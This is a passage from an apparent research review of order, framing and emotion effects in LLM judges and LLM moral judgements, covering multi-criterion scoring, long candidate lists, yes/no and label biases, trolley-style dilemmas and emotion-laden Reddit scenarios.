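To save time, developers often ask a judge to score several criteria in one reply. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested this format with six criteria for stories and four for summaries, again rotating their order. The judges gave each criterion a whole-number score from 1 to 5 without explaining the score.

A criterion's position in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. For example, Qwen3.5-9B scored how engaging a story was 0.52 points above its usual average when that criterion came first, and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

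Two processes could produce such shifts. One is a position effect, in which a judge tends to score the first criterion higher whatever it is. The other is carry-over from earlier scores. The judge writes its scores one after another, so its input for the third criterion includes the first two scores, and a low score for one quality could lower the next. Psychologists call the human equivalent a halo effect, in which a strong impression of one quality affects ratings of the others.

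Correlated scores are not enough to demonstrate carry-over, because a good story is often both coherent and engaging. The test has to hold the text fixed and change what precedes the score. Suppose a judge rates a chatbot's reply for harm, fairness and honesty, with a high score always meaning a good result. The reply is fair but harmful. Rotating the three criteria in both directions gives six orders, two of which put honesty second:

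- fairness, honesty, harm
- harm, honesty, fairness

If only position affected the ratings, honesty would get the same average score in both cases. A difference, such as an average of 3.9 after the high fairness score and 3.2 after the low harm score, must come from what preceded it.

Even then, the word "harm" might have lowered the honesty score, rather than the low score the judge gave for harm. To separate these effects, an experimenter can also collect honesty scores with two other prompts, one that mentions only honesty and one that lists all the criteria but asks only for the honesty score. Suppose honesty averages 3.8 when the prompt mentions only honesty, 3.7 when it lists harm first but asks for no harm score, and 3.2 when the judge scores harm first. Listing harm then lowers the honesty score by 0.1 points, and scoring harm lowers it by another 0.5.

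The experiment by Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues doesn't show which process was at work. They averaged each criterion's scores by its place in the order, regardless of which criteria came before it. In the rubric test they also scored the same criteria one at a time, but those prompts described every score level and the combined prompt didn't. Carry-over is plausible, since in Temkit's experiment earlier verdicts in a conversation pulled later ones towards them, but those verdicts were about different items.

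#### Harm, then fairness, then honesty

The distinction matters for safety evaluations that always ask about harm, fairness and honesty in the same order. A plain position effect shifts every reply's honesty score by roughly the same amount. This mostly preserves the ranking of replies, but it can move them across a pass mark and makes comparisons between criteria unreliable. Shifts of up to 0.8 points could lead an evaluator to conclude that a chatbot is less honest than it is fair only because the honesty question came last.

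Carry-over would be a bigger problem because its size would depend on the reply. If losing a point on harm also lowered the fairness and honesty scores by 0.2 each, it would reduce the total by 1.4 points instead of 1. The evaluation would then count harm more heavily than its designers intended, and the three scores would look independent when they were not.

The criteria in the experiment were qualities such as coherence and relevance, so the size of either effect for moral criteria is unknown. An evaluator can measure both effects by rotating the order of the criteria on a sample of replies and scoring the same sample with a separate call for each criterion. Rotation averages out the effect of position but leaves any carry-over between criteria, while separate calls remove both effects but require one call per criterion.

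### Very long lists of candidates

A model that selects a diagnosis or a search result may have to choose among hundreds of candidates. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models lists of 5 to 160 candidates, or up to 640 for medical diagnosis, with one correct answer in each list. GPT-5.4's accuracy on diagnosis fell from 98.5% with 5 candidates to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

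This decline alone doesn't show an order effect, because more candidates make any choice harder. But the models also favoured candidates near the top of the list. The correct diagnoses were spread evenly over 160 places, yet Llama-3.1-8B chose a candidate from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, and Qwen3-30B 46% of the time. The pattern persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering, which rules out a simple preference for small numbers.

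Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the diagnosis task fell from 85% to 9% as the list grew from 5 to 160 candidates. Prompt length explains little of this decline. In a separate test, adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered the model's accuracy by at most 5.5 points, although a list of 160 diagnoses makes a longer prompt than that.

Lin and colleagues tested whether position affects the search itself, since a model that can't identify the right candidate might just fall back on an early one. They kept the wrong candidates fixed and moved only the correct one. Llama-3.1-8B found the correct candidate less often the later it appeared, and the disadvantage grew with the length of the list. When the correct candidate was inserted late, the model often still chose the wrong one it had favoured when the correct one was absent. For some stronger models, accuracy rose slightly again at the very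 end of the list.

Shuffling the list several times and combining the choices raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 candidates. Choosing first within small groups and then among the winners gave a similar gain. Both methods can end with a comparison among far fewer candidates, so some of the improvement may come from the shorter list rather than the change of order.

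## Do moral judgements depend on the order of cases, options or considerations?

People judge some acceptable actions more harshly after considering a worse one. Language models' moral choices can change with the order of the options, and with whether the model gives its verdict before or after its explanation. There is much less evidence on whether one moral case affects a model's judgement of the next, or whether the order of considerations within a case matters.

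### One case after another

Psychologists often study order effects in moral judgement with two versions of the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the train's path. Most people accept diverting the train and reject pushing.

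In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, by Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), 162 people judged the diverting and pushing cases in one of the two possible orders. They rated whether the person in each case should act, from 1 (certainly not) to 6 (certainly). Ratings of diverting the train were 0.60 standard deviations lower when Push came first, but ratings of pushing did not depend on the order. Wiegmann and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in earlier experiments. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent such effects. Mihailov and colleagues cite Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), who found that the order of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements and even which moral principles they endorsed.

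One explanation is that the thought of pushing someone causes an aversion that lingers when people turn to the Switch case, which would be emotional anchoring in the strict sense. Wiegmann and Waldmann propose instead that Push draws attention to the path from the action to the death. When people then read Switch, they notice the same kind of path there more. In the reverse order, Switch draws attention to a direct path from the action to the rescue, which Push lacks because the rescue there depends on the death.

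To test these theories, Mihailov and colleagues replaced the people with teacups and asked 311 participants whether to break one cup to save five. Participants were less willing to divert a toy train towards one cup after considering throwing a cup (by 0.45 standard deviations), and more willing to throw a cup after considering the diversion (by 0.27). Lingering aversion is an unlikely cause, because teacups arouse little emotion. The attention theory doesn't fully explain the result either, because it predicts an effect in only one direction.

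A worse case can also have the opposite effect. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a paper on honesty in language models, cites a 1968 finding that a bad deed seems less severe after a worse one. The human evidence therefore does not support a single prediction for models.

### What a "no" can mean

Most tests on models vary the order of the options within one case. Suppose a model is asked, "Do you approve of killing the tyrant? Answer yes or no." The answer "no" may reflect disapproval of the killing, a bias towards the word "no" or a bias towards the last option. Repeating the prompt cannot distinguish between these explanations.

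A model's preference for a label can easily be mistaken for a moral preference. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an early experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2". Renaming them "(A)" and "(B)" changed the choices of LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and often reversed its apparent preferences. Swapping the labels between the two outcomes also changed the results.

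The original scenarios also distributed the different kinds of people unevenly between the two labels. If Case 1 spared the younger group in 60% of scenarios, for instance, a model that always chose Case 1 would seem to prefer saving the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models no longer showed clear preferences on several dimensions.

### Huang's test on one dilemma

Huang separates these explanations by changing one part of the question at a time. The test uses twenty dilemmas, most of them based on historical events, including one about tyrannicide. In the simplest form of the test, the model gets four versions of the question, which combine "approve" or "oppose" with "yes or no" or "no or yes". The table shows invented percentages of "yes" answers for the tyrant dilemma.

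| Question | "Answer yes or no" | "Answer no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of killing the tyrant? | 40% | 70% |
| Do you oppose killing the tyrant? | 20% | 50% |

Someone who treats "approve" and "oppose" as opposites should give percentages that add up to 100% in each column. The bias in a column is therefore

bias = P(yes to "approve") + P(yes to "oppose") − 1

The bias is −0.4 when "yes" comes first and +0.2 when "no" comes first. The average, −0.1, is the pull towards the word "no". Half the difference between the two values, −0.3, is the pull towards the option printed last. These add up to the bias of −0.4 in the usual "yes or no" format.

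Averaging the four cells cancels these pulls and shows which way the model leans overall. It supports the killing in 40% and 70% of its answers to the first question, and in 80% and 50% of its answers to the second, for an average of 60%. An experimenter who used only the top-left version, where support is 40%, would have concluded that the model leans against the killing.

This test still can't separate a bias towards the word "no" from a bias towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang therefore replaces the words with arbitrary labels, such as the letters A and B, and varies which letter means yes. The table shows invented percentages of answers that mean yes, whichever letter the model used.

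| Answer instruction | Approve? | Oppose? |
|---|---|---|
| "A" for yes or "B" for no | 80% | 60% |
| "B" for no or "A" for yes | 90% | 70% |
| "B" for yes or "A" for no | 70% | 50% |
| "A" for no or "B" for yes | 80% | 60% |

The model answers yes 10 points more often when A stands for yes (75% against 65%), so it slightly favours the letter A. It also answers yes 10 points more often when the yes option comes second, so it slightly favours the last position. But its average over all eight cells is 70%, while a consistent model would average 50%. This model tends to agree with the question, even though it can't sensibly both approve of the killing and oppose it. Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment. It is +0.4 here, on the same scale from −1 to 1.

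### Surface effects and hidden ones

Huang tested ten models with various reasoning settings in 1.35 million trials, each in a fresh conversation. The main results use 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about veterinary cases. The table shows results for seven models with reasoning switched off or set to none. Negative numbers mean a pull towards "no" or the last option, and positive numbers mean a pull towards "yes" or the first option.

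| Model | Total bias, "yes or no" | From the word | From the position | Verdict attachment, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
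| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's total of −0.91 means it answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over questions about approving and opposing the same actions. This apparently strong tendency to reject almost disappeared when letters replaced the words. The model then favoured one of the two letters by about 0.40. Only 11 dilemmas had complete enough data for its letter test, so both estimates from that test are less certain than most.

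GPT-5.6 Luna showed the reverse pattern. It seemed almost unbiased with "yes" and "no", but with letters it gave the answer meaning yes about 71% of the time, averaged over both questions. This verdict attachment was nearly as strong with the numerals 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). GPT-5.4-mini also showed verdict attachment with letters, though it had almost no bias on ordinary yes/no questions. Claude Opus 5 showed no clear attachment, so not all newer models share this tendency.

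The results also depend on how the experimenter reverses the question. In a further test, Huang asked about the opposite action instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Luna also showed a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no", where the first test had found almost none. Its attachment may come partly from how it handles the word "oppose", so it isn't safe to treat the attachment as a general tendency to agree.

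#### Is the judgement itself unstable?

Models gave steadier answers when they rated how acceptable an action was. Huang varied the wording, the numerical range, the direction of the scale and whether the question was about the action or its alternative. On a scale from −1 to 1, ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across these versions, after subtracting run-to-run noise.

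Models also answered in their own words, without a yes/no choice or labels, and other models classified the answers. Of the 23,035 responses, 97.5% committed to one course of action. Across dilemmas, the rate at which models chose each action correlated strongly with their ratings (median correlation 0.87). Much of the yes/no bias therefore seems to arise when a model has to express its view as one of a set of fixed answers. A safety filter that accepts only "yes" or "no" would still act on the biased answer.

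Reasoning reduced the largest biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 when it could reason, and Luna's verdict attachment halved to about +0.22 at high reasoning effort. But in Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost removed the pull towards the last option and left the pull towards "no".

The size of an order effect can also change over time. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's order effect shrank by about half, from −0.18 to −0.09, under the same model name. Its total yes/no bias stayed at −0.27. The comparison was small, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

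### Which of two wrongs is worse?

Order can also affect a ranking of moral principles. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. They used seven principles and six levels of severity, and showed every pair in both orders.

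A model that weighs the principles consistently should produce a ranking. If it judges physical harm worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disloyalty, it should also judge physical harm worse than disloyalty. Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 combinations of model and severity level. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in both orders at three of the six levels.

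Random sampling does not explain the changes, because the researchers read the probability of each choice directly from the model's output. But a ranking of seven principles depends on 21 comparisons, and a change in one close comparison can alter it, so the figure of 26 in 30 shows how common changes were, not how large. Some changes were large. For example, at one severity level, reversing the pairs moved physical harm from the worst violation in Grok's ranking to the second least bad.

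Averaging over both orders and all severity levels made the models look more consistent. Four of the five then had similar rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people in an earlier experiment had judged. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Order is only part of the reason for this mismatch, since the researchers also averaged over different stories.

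### Verdict first or explanation first

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. They normally gave the verdict first and then explained it. On a sample of 100 posts, the researchers also asked for the explanation first.

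With the explanation first, the model's own account of the conflict is part of its input when it reaches the verdict.

| Model | Verdict varied across three identical runs | Verdict changed with explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30% |

The two columns are not fully comparable. The first covers the full collection, in which more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party. The second covers a sample with equal numbers of posts for each of GPT-4.1's four main verdicts. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were the most likely to change, and they make up a larger share of the sample, so its noise floor is probably higher than the figures in the first column. The difference for Claude could be mostly chance, but the differences for GPT-4.1 and Qwen are probably too large for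 that.

The verdicts also shifted in a consistent direction. In a larger sample that included edited posts, the models blamed everyone or no one in 20.5% of cases when they wrote the explanation first, compared with 15.2% when they gave the verdict first. Writing the explanation first seems to make a model somewhat less likely to put all the blame on one person.

People may be less sensitive than models to this kind of order. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), participants answered questions about the details of a case either before or after making a moral judgement. The order made no detectable difference in any of 25 scenarios, perhaps because people had considered those details before judging either way. The comparison with models is loose, however, because answering set questions is easier than writing a full explanation.

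The placement of the instructions mattered about as much as the order of the answer. Moving them from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts. Removing them, so that the model just replied to the post, changed 55%. Another model classified these free replies, and human annotators agreed on the category only 66% of the time, so some of the 55% is classification error.

#### Persuasive sentences

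van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added short persuasive cues to the posts. These changed 10.8% of verdicts, not far above the average noise floor of 8.3%, but some had a consistent effect. Saying that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Other people's opinions are weak evidence about a conflict, so a small shift isn't clearly a mistake.

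Adding a self-defence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" had the opposite of its intended effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. When that self-defence replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

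The narrator's point of view mattered more than any of these cues. Retelling the post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and a new first-person version changed 21.3%. Both versions also removed the forum's distinctive language, so grammatical person can't fully explain the changes.

### The missing experiments

Huang presented each dilemma separately in the main comparisons, as did van Nuenen and Sachdeva. *Think Before You Lie* also used isolated dilemmas and identifies the effect of presenting them in sequence as an open question. These results therefore can't show whether reading the Push case first would lower a model's rating of Switch. They also don't show how reordering the moral considerations within a case would affect the model's judgement.

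Direct evidence on both questions appears limited. Temkit found that earlier verdicts pull later ones towards them, so the order of dilemmas could plausibly affect moral judgements. Bessis and colleagues found a recency effect in criminal cases, so order within a dilemma could plausibly matter too. But the models in the Bessis study were judging guilt, which is a question of fact, and a model may combine moral reasons differently.

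#### Two dilemmas in one conversation

An experimenter could test how one dilemma affects another by having a model rate Switch after each of three openings: an unrelated neutral case, the Push case without a question, and the Push case with a request to rate it. Suppose the average ratings of Switch are 4.5, 4.2 and 3.8. Reading about Push then lowers the rating by 0.3 points, and rating Push lowers it by another 0.4. The second reduction would come from the model's earlier answer about Push or from having to rate any case first. A fourth opening, in which the model rates the neutral case, would help to separate these two explanations.

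Running the same design with Switch first would show whether models share the human asymmetry. Replacing the people with teacups would help show whether emotional content is necessary. The dilemmas should be new, because models' training data probably includes trolley problems and the human results. Numerical ratings would avoid most of the yes/no biases that Huang found.

The experiment also needs many pairs of dilemmas, not just many runs of a few. If ratings vary as much as in the earlier example of 20 cases, 40 pairs with 20 runs each would be enough to detect an average shift of 0.3 points.

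#### The same reasons in a different order

As an example of considerations within a case, suppose the cashier admits to taking the £200 and the question is how wrong it was. The theft seems worse because a colleague took the blame and the owner was already in debt. It seems less bad because the cashier needed medicine for a child and left a note promising to repay the money. The story makes sense whichever of these facts comes first.

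With W for a fact that makes the theft seem worse and L for one that makes it seem less bad, there are six possible patterns:

- WWLL and LLWW
- WLWL and LWLW
- WLLW and LWWL

Comparing only the first two would show whether late facts have more influence than early ones overall. Using all six, and rotating which fact fills each position, would let the experimenter estimate the relative influence of each of the four positions. A simple reversal could miss extra weight that a model gives to both the first and last facts, because the two effects would largely cancel out.

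In half of the runs, the prompt should also include a note that a program randomized the order of the facts, to test whether the model treats order as a sign of emphasis.

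## Do stated emotions change moral judgements?

Many models rate the same act as more acceptable when the narrator reports a positive emotion and less acceptable when the emotion is negative. The shift exceeds one point on a seven-point scale in one small model and is close to zero in some stronger ones. Part of the shift may be reasonable, because a person's remorse or pride can affect how others should judge what they did.

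### Feelings as evidence

Affect-as-information is a theory from psychology that people often treat their feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging. A juror who feels queasy after a bad lunch may take this as a sign that the defendant did something repellent. If the juror attributes the feeling to the lunch, it should lose its influence, because the theory applies only to feelings that seem relevant.

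The juror's queasiness is an incidental emotion, one whose cause has nothing to do with the judgement. Early experiments suggested that incidental disgust, from a bitter drink for example, makes people judge moral offences more harshly. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 studies and found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations. The estimate fell to −0.01 when they allowed for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more easily. They treat even 0.11 as an upper limit because many of the experiments had other flaws. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two large experiments, with 1,412 participants in total, that also found no direct effect.

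The effect may not be specific to disgust either. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The ice water produced the harshest judgements. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024) still treats it as unclear whether incidental disgust affects moral judgement at all.

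In these experiments the person judging feels the emotion, whereas a model reads about someone else's. Saim and Jiang suggest that a similar pattern could still arise because the people who wrote the training text let their feelings influence their moral judgements. A model may have learned from that text which emotion words tend to accompany approval or blame, which wouldn't require it to feel anything.

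### Twelve emotions and seven models

Saim and Jiang took 4,678 everyday situations from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, choosing ones in which people disagree about the moral norm. For each, GPT-5.1 picked a positive emotion (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride or relief) and a negative one (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse or sadness), then inserted each emotion into a separate copy of the text.

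Seven models rated the original and the two emotional versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The table shows the average change from the original rating. The last column is the difference between the positive and negative versions.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 |
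| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

All seven models gave higher average ratings to the version with a positive emotion than to the one with a negative emotion, but only four both raised their ratings for positive emotions and lowered them for negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that smaller models are more susceptible. This holds within the Llama and Qwen families, although Llama-3.3-70B's ratings shifted more than those of two models less than half its size. The shifts were about as large in a separate set of situations where most people agree on the norm, so the effect is not limited to contested cases.

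The rating prompt probably increased the shifts by encouraging the model to find differences. It showed all three versions together, told the model to consider how much the emotions changed the acceptability of the act, and required a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. The experiment doesn't show how large the shifts would be if each version appeared alone.

### A contrast set about dinner

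Saim and Jiang also tested 1,008 claims about what someone deserves or may fairly expect. The claims come in groups of four that differ by a few words, and in each group two are reasonable and two are unreasonable. In one group, a person says they are justified in expecting a boyfriend to take them to dinner, and gives a different reason in each claim. The ratings below are invented, but their averages match a worked example in the paper.

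| Reason | Label | Original | "Feeling remorse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is their anniversary | Reasonable | 6 | 4 |
| It is the speaker's birthday | Reasonable | 5 | 4 |
| The boyfriend's brother has died | Unreasonable | 4 | 5 |
| The speaker cheated on him | Unreasonable | 2 | 4 |

The reasonable claims originally average 5.5 and the unreasonable ones 3.0, a gap of 2.5 points. With remorse added, the averages are 4.0 and 4.5, a gap of −0.5. The paper calls any narrowing of the gap a collapse and any reversal of its sign a flip, so this group counts as both.

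| Model | Collapse: positive / negative | Flip: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% / 51% | 11% / 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 52% / 40% | 18% / 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% / 42% | 14% / 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26% / 50% | 7% / 7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 18% / 58% | 3% / 4% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26% / 44% | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18% / 30% | 4% / 3% |

The collapse rates are hard to interpret because even a tiny narrowing of the gap counts as a collapse. If adding an emotion changed ratings at random, the gap would narrow about as often as it widened, and the collapse rate could easily approach 50%. Negative emotions also narrowed the gap by lowering the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones, which were already closer to the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall.

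Flips are stronger evidence, particularly in the three most affected models, where 11% to 20% of groups flipped. But the paper reports no flip rate for reruns of the original claims. The rates of 3% or 4% are only eight to ten groups, and chance could produce some of those flips when the original gap is small.

A flip means that the model now rates the unreasonable claims higher on average. This can happen without the model changing its verdict on any single claim from acceptable to unacceptable. The same emotion can mean different things within a group. For example, remorse makes sense in someone who has cheated on a partner, but it is puzzling in someone looking forward to an anniversary dinner.

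### Remorse, relief and other exceptions

Remorse is a negative emotion, but it often raised acceptability ratings. In situations where most people agree on the norm, it raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by an average of 1.79 points. Relief is a positive emotion, but it lowered some models' ratings. In the same situations, it lowered Gemini-3-Flash's ratings by 0.44 points, and pride had a similar effect on that model.

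Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows the narrator recognises the wrong, while relief implies that the narrator expected trouble. Pride about a questionable act can suggest callousness. When Saim and Jiang left out relief and remorse, all seven models on average rated positive versions of the contested situations above the originals and negative versions below them, though Gemini-3-Flash rated the positive versions only 0.01 points higher. They chose these exclusions after seeing the results, so the cleaner pattern is partly a product of that choice.

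The same emotion can also shift different models' ratings in opposite directions, so valence alone cannot explain the effect. Adding compassion to unreasonable claims raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.47 points and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 1.48.

Comparisons between emotions are also weakened because GPT-5.1 matched the emotions to the situations instead of assigning them at random, although it used them about equally often. If it gave remorse mostly to acts that already seemed wrong, those acts started with low ratings and had more room to rise. Part of the remorse effect could therefore come from the situations.

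### Is the shift a mistake?

Remorse can be relevant to how harshly to judge a person, as it is in sentencing, but not to whether the act was permissible. The rating scale did not separate these questions, because its top rating, "entirely acceptable or praiseworthy", covered both whether the act was permissible and whether the person deserved credit for it.

An emotion is a better reason to change a permissibility rating when it is the motive for the act. Someone who withholds bad news "out of compassion" has given a reason for doing so, and a model that then rates the act as more permissible may be reasoning much as a thoughtful person would. The narrator's sadness is a weaker reason because it could accompany almost any act, right or wrong.

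#### The comparison with people

Four people rated all three versions of 100 of the everyday situations. The table shows each person's average rating of the originals and how much it changed with each kind of emotion.

| Annotator | Original rating | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 3.55 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 4.07 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
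| 4 | 3.87 | +0.08 | +0.85 |
| **Mean** | 3.82 | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Only the first annotator's judgements moved in the direction of the emotion in both cases. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not shift systematically as the models do, and they call this difference an alignment gap.

Four people are too few to support such a general claim. If we treat them as a random sample of people, the 95% interval for the average human shift runs from about −0.2 to +0.6 for positive emotions and from −0.5 to +1.0 for negative ones. Those ranges exclude shifts as large as Qwen-3-8B's, but they include both shifts for GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The model averages also cover all 4,678 situations, whereas the annotators rated only 100.

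Seeing all three versions may have influenced the annotators too. Someone who notices that only the emotion has changed may deliberately keep the ratings consistent or assume that the emotion is supposed to matter. The annotators and the models did agree on remorse, which raised the ratings of all four people. The models' behaviour here may reflect an ordinary human view of remorse.

#### An author among the test subjects

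GPT-5.1 chose the emotions and wrote the variants, then rated them along with the other models. Its instructions were to pick emotions that would create a strong moral contrast, which probably made the shifts larger than randomly chosen emotions would have, possibly for every model. GPT-5.1's own shifts were among the smallest, although it might have been expected to be the most affected because it chose the contrasts. The experiment doesn't show whether familiarity with its own variants made its ratings steadier.

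#### Giving the emotion to someone else

A cleaner experiment would assign emotions at random, show each version in a separate prompt and leave out the instruction to consider emotion. It would also give the same emotion to someone whose feelings have no bearing on the act. The person who reports the case is a safer choice than a bystander, because a bystander's disgust at the act is a form of disapproval. A bystander could work only if the emotion had an unrelated cause.

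Take the post about buying a puppy from a breeder. In one version, the buyer is sad. In another, the clerk who typed up the post is sad about news from home. Two neutral versions instead mention that the buyer or the clerk is standing in a kitchen. Suppose the average ratings are:

| Person described | In a kitchen | Sad | Effect of sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 4.9 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| Clerk | 4.9 | 4.8 | −0.1 |

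The clerk's sadness should not affect the rating, so the loss of 0.1 points is an error. The remaining 0.3 points are lost only when the buyer is the one who is sad, and that loss may or may not be justified. The clerk version is also closer to research on incidental emotion in people, because the clerk's sadness has nothing to do with the case.

This design could also test for emotional anchoring in the strict sense if half of the runs mentioned the sadness at the end of the post. Saim and Jiang used phrases that come before the act or modify its description, so their results show that stated emotion has an effect, but not that stating it early strengthens the effect.

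### Vivid suffering

The emotion in a moral case often belongs to the people who stand to be harmed or helped. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. They then changed the story in three ways:

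- The emotional version adds the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help, heard on a recording.
- The consequentialist version points out that killing the leader could prevent deaths and further crimes.
- The relational version replaces the hostages with the reader's family.

Each model answered every version 60 times, with the two actions in both orders and the question in three forms. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule in all three variations. The emotional details raised the probability of breaking it by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, depending on the company that made the model. Spelling out the consequences raised it by 8 to 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, responded more to emotional details and relationships than to consequences.

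Models that rarely broke the rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as those that often did.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma, which avoids a problem with the four annotators' ratings. The emotional details made people 10.5 points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action (95% interval 4 to 18). This suggests that people respond to emotional salience, at least when it concerns a victim's suffering. The result is compatible with the doubts about incidental disgust, because the suffering is part of the dilemma.

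The researchers conclude that people respond most to relationships and emotion, while most models respond most to consequences. The finding about people is uncertain because the intervals for the shifts for relationships (12.2 points), emotion (10.5) and consequences (8.3) overlap widely, and because people were instructed to follow their first intuition.

Agreement with people on the original dilemmas is also a poor predictor of whether a model responds to emotion in the same cases as people do. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation between its emotional shifts and the human ones was −0.12 across the 20 dilemmas. For OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, which agreed with people less often on the originals, it was 0.61. With so few dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance.

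It is harder to say whether the models were wrong to shift. Suffering is a reason to help, but anyone would assume that hostages are frightened, so the screams add little new information. The emotional versions are also longer, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant additions. Their emotional details always favour breaking the rule, and a version in which the gang leader begs for his life might have pushed the models the other way. Sauter and Schirmer were able to strengthen or weaken the effect by altering one Llama model's internal activity, but this doesn't show how strong the effect should be.

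### Emotional appeals in both directions

Blandfort and colleagues tested every cue in both directions. In their rescue task, five models chose which group to save, such as five young people or six old ones. The emotional cue was a statement that one choice would make the user happy. The researchers compared it with a stated preference, a claim about what a good assistant would do, a survey result and a vague rumour about what people prefer.

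They also used questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. One describes a grandson and a grandmother trying to book a taxi and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone, although the text does not include this information. A cue backfires if it makes the model less likely to choose the group the cue favours. The table shows backfires as a share of the statistically significant effects.

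| Cue | Average shift, rescue task | Backfires, rescue task | Backfires, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's happiness | 15.6 points | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| User's preference | 15.6 points | 10.1% | 7.8% |
| What a good assistant would do | 16.2 points | 31.4% | 14.3% |
| Survey result | 10.7 points | 30.9% | 1.8% |
| Vague rumour | 6.7 points | 37.5% | 21.2% |

Chance explains little of these shifts. For models with reasoning switched off, rerunning the prompts without any cue changed the average choice rate by only 1.1 points in the rescue task and 1.7 points on BBQ.

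The first two rows suggest that the user's happiness had no special effect in the rescue task, since a plain preference shifted choices by the same average amount. The two cues appeared in different places in the prompt, so the comparison isn't exact, but the request itself may account for most of the effect. On BBQ the emotional cue had a stronger effect, but the "preference" cue there gave the user's opinion about the correct answer rather than a plain preference.

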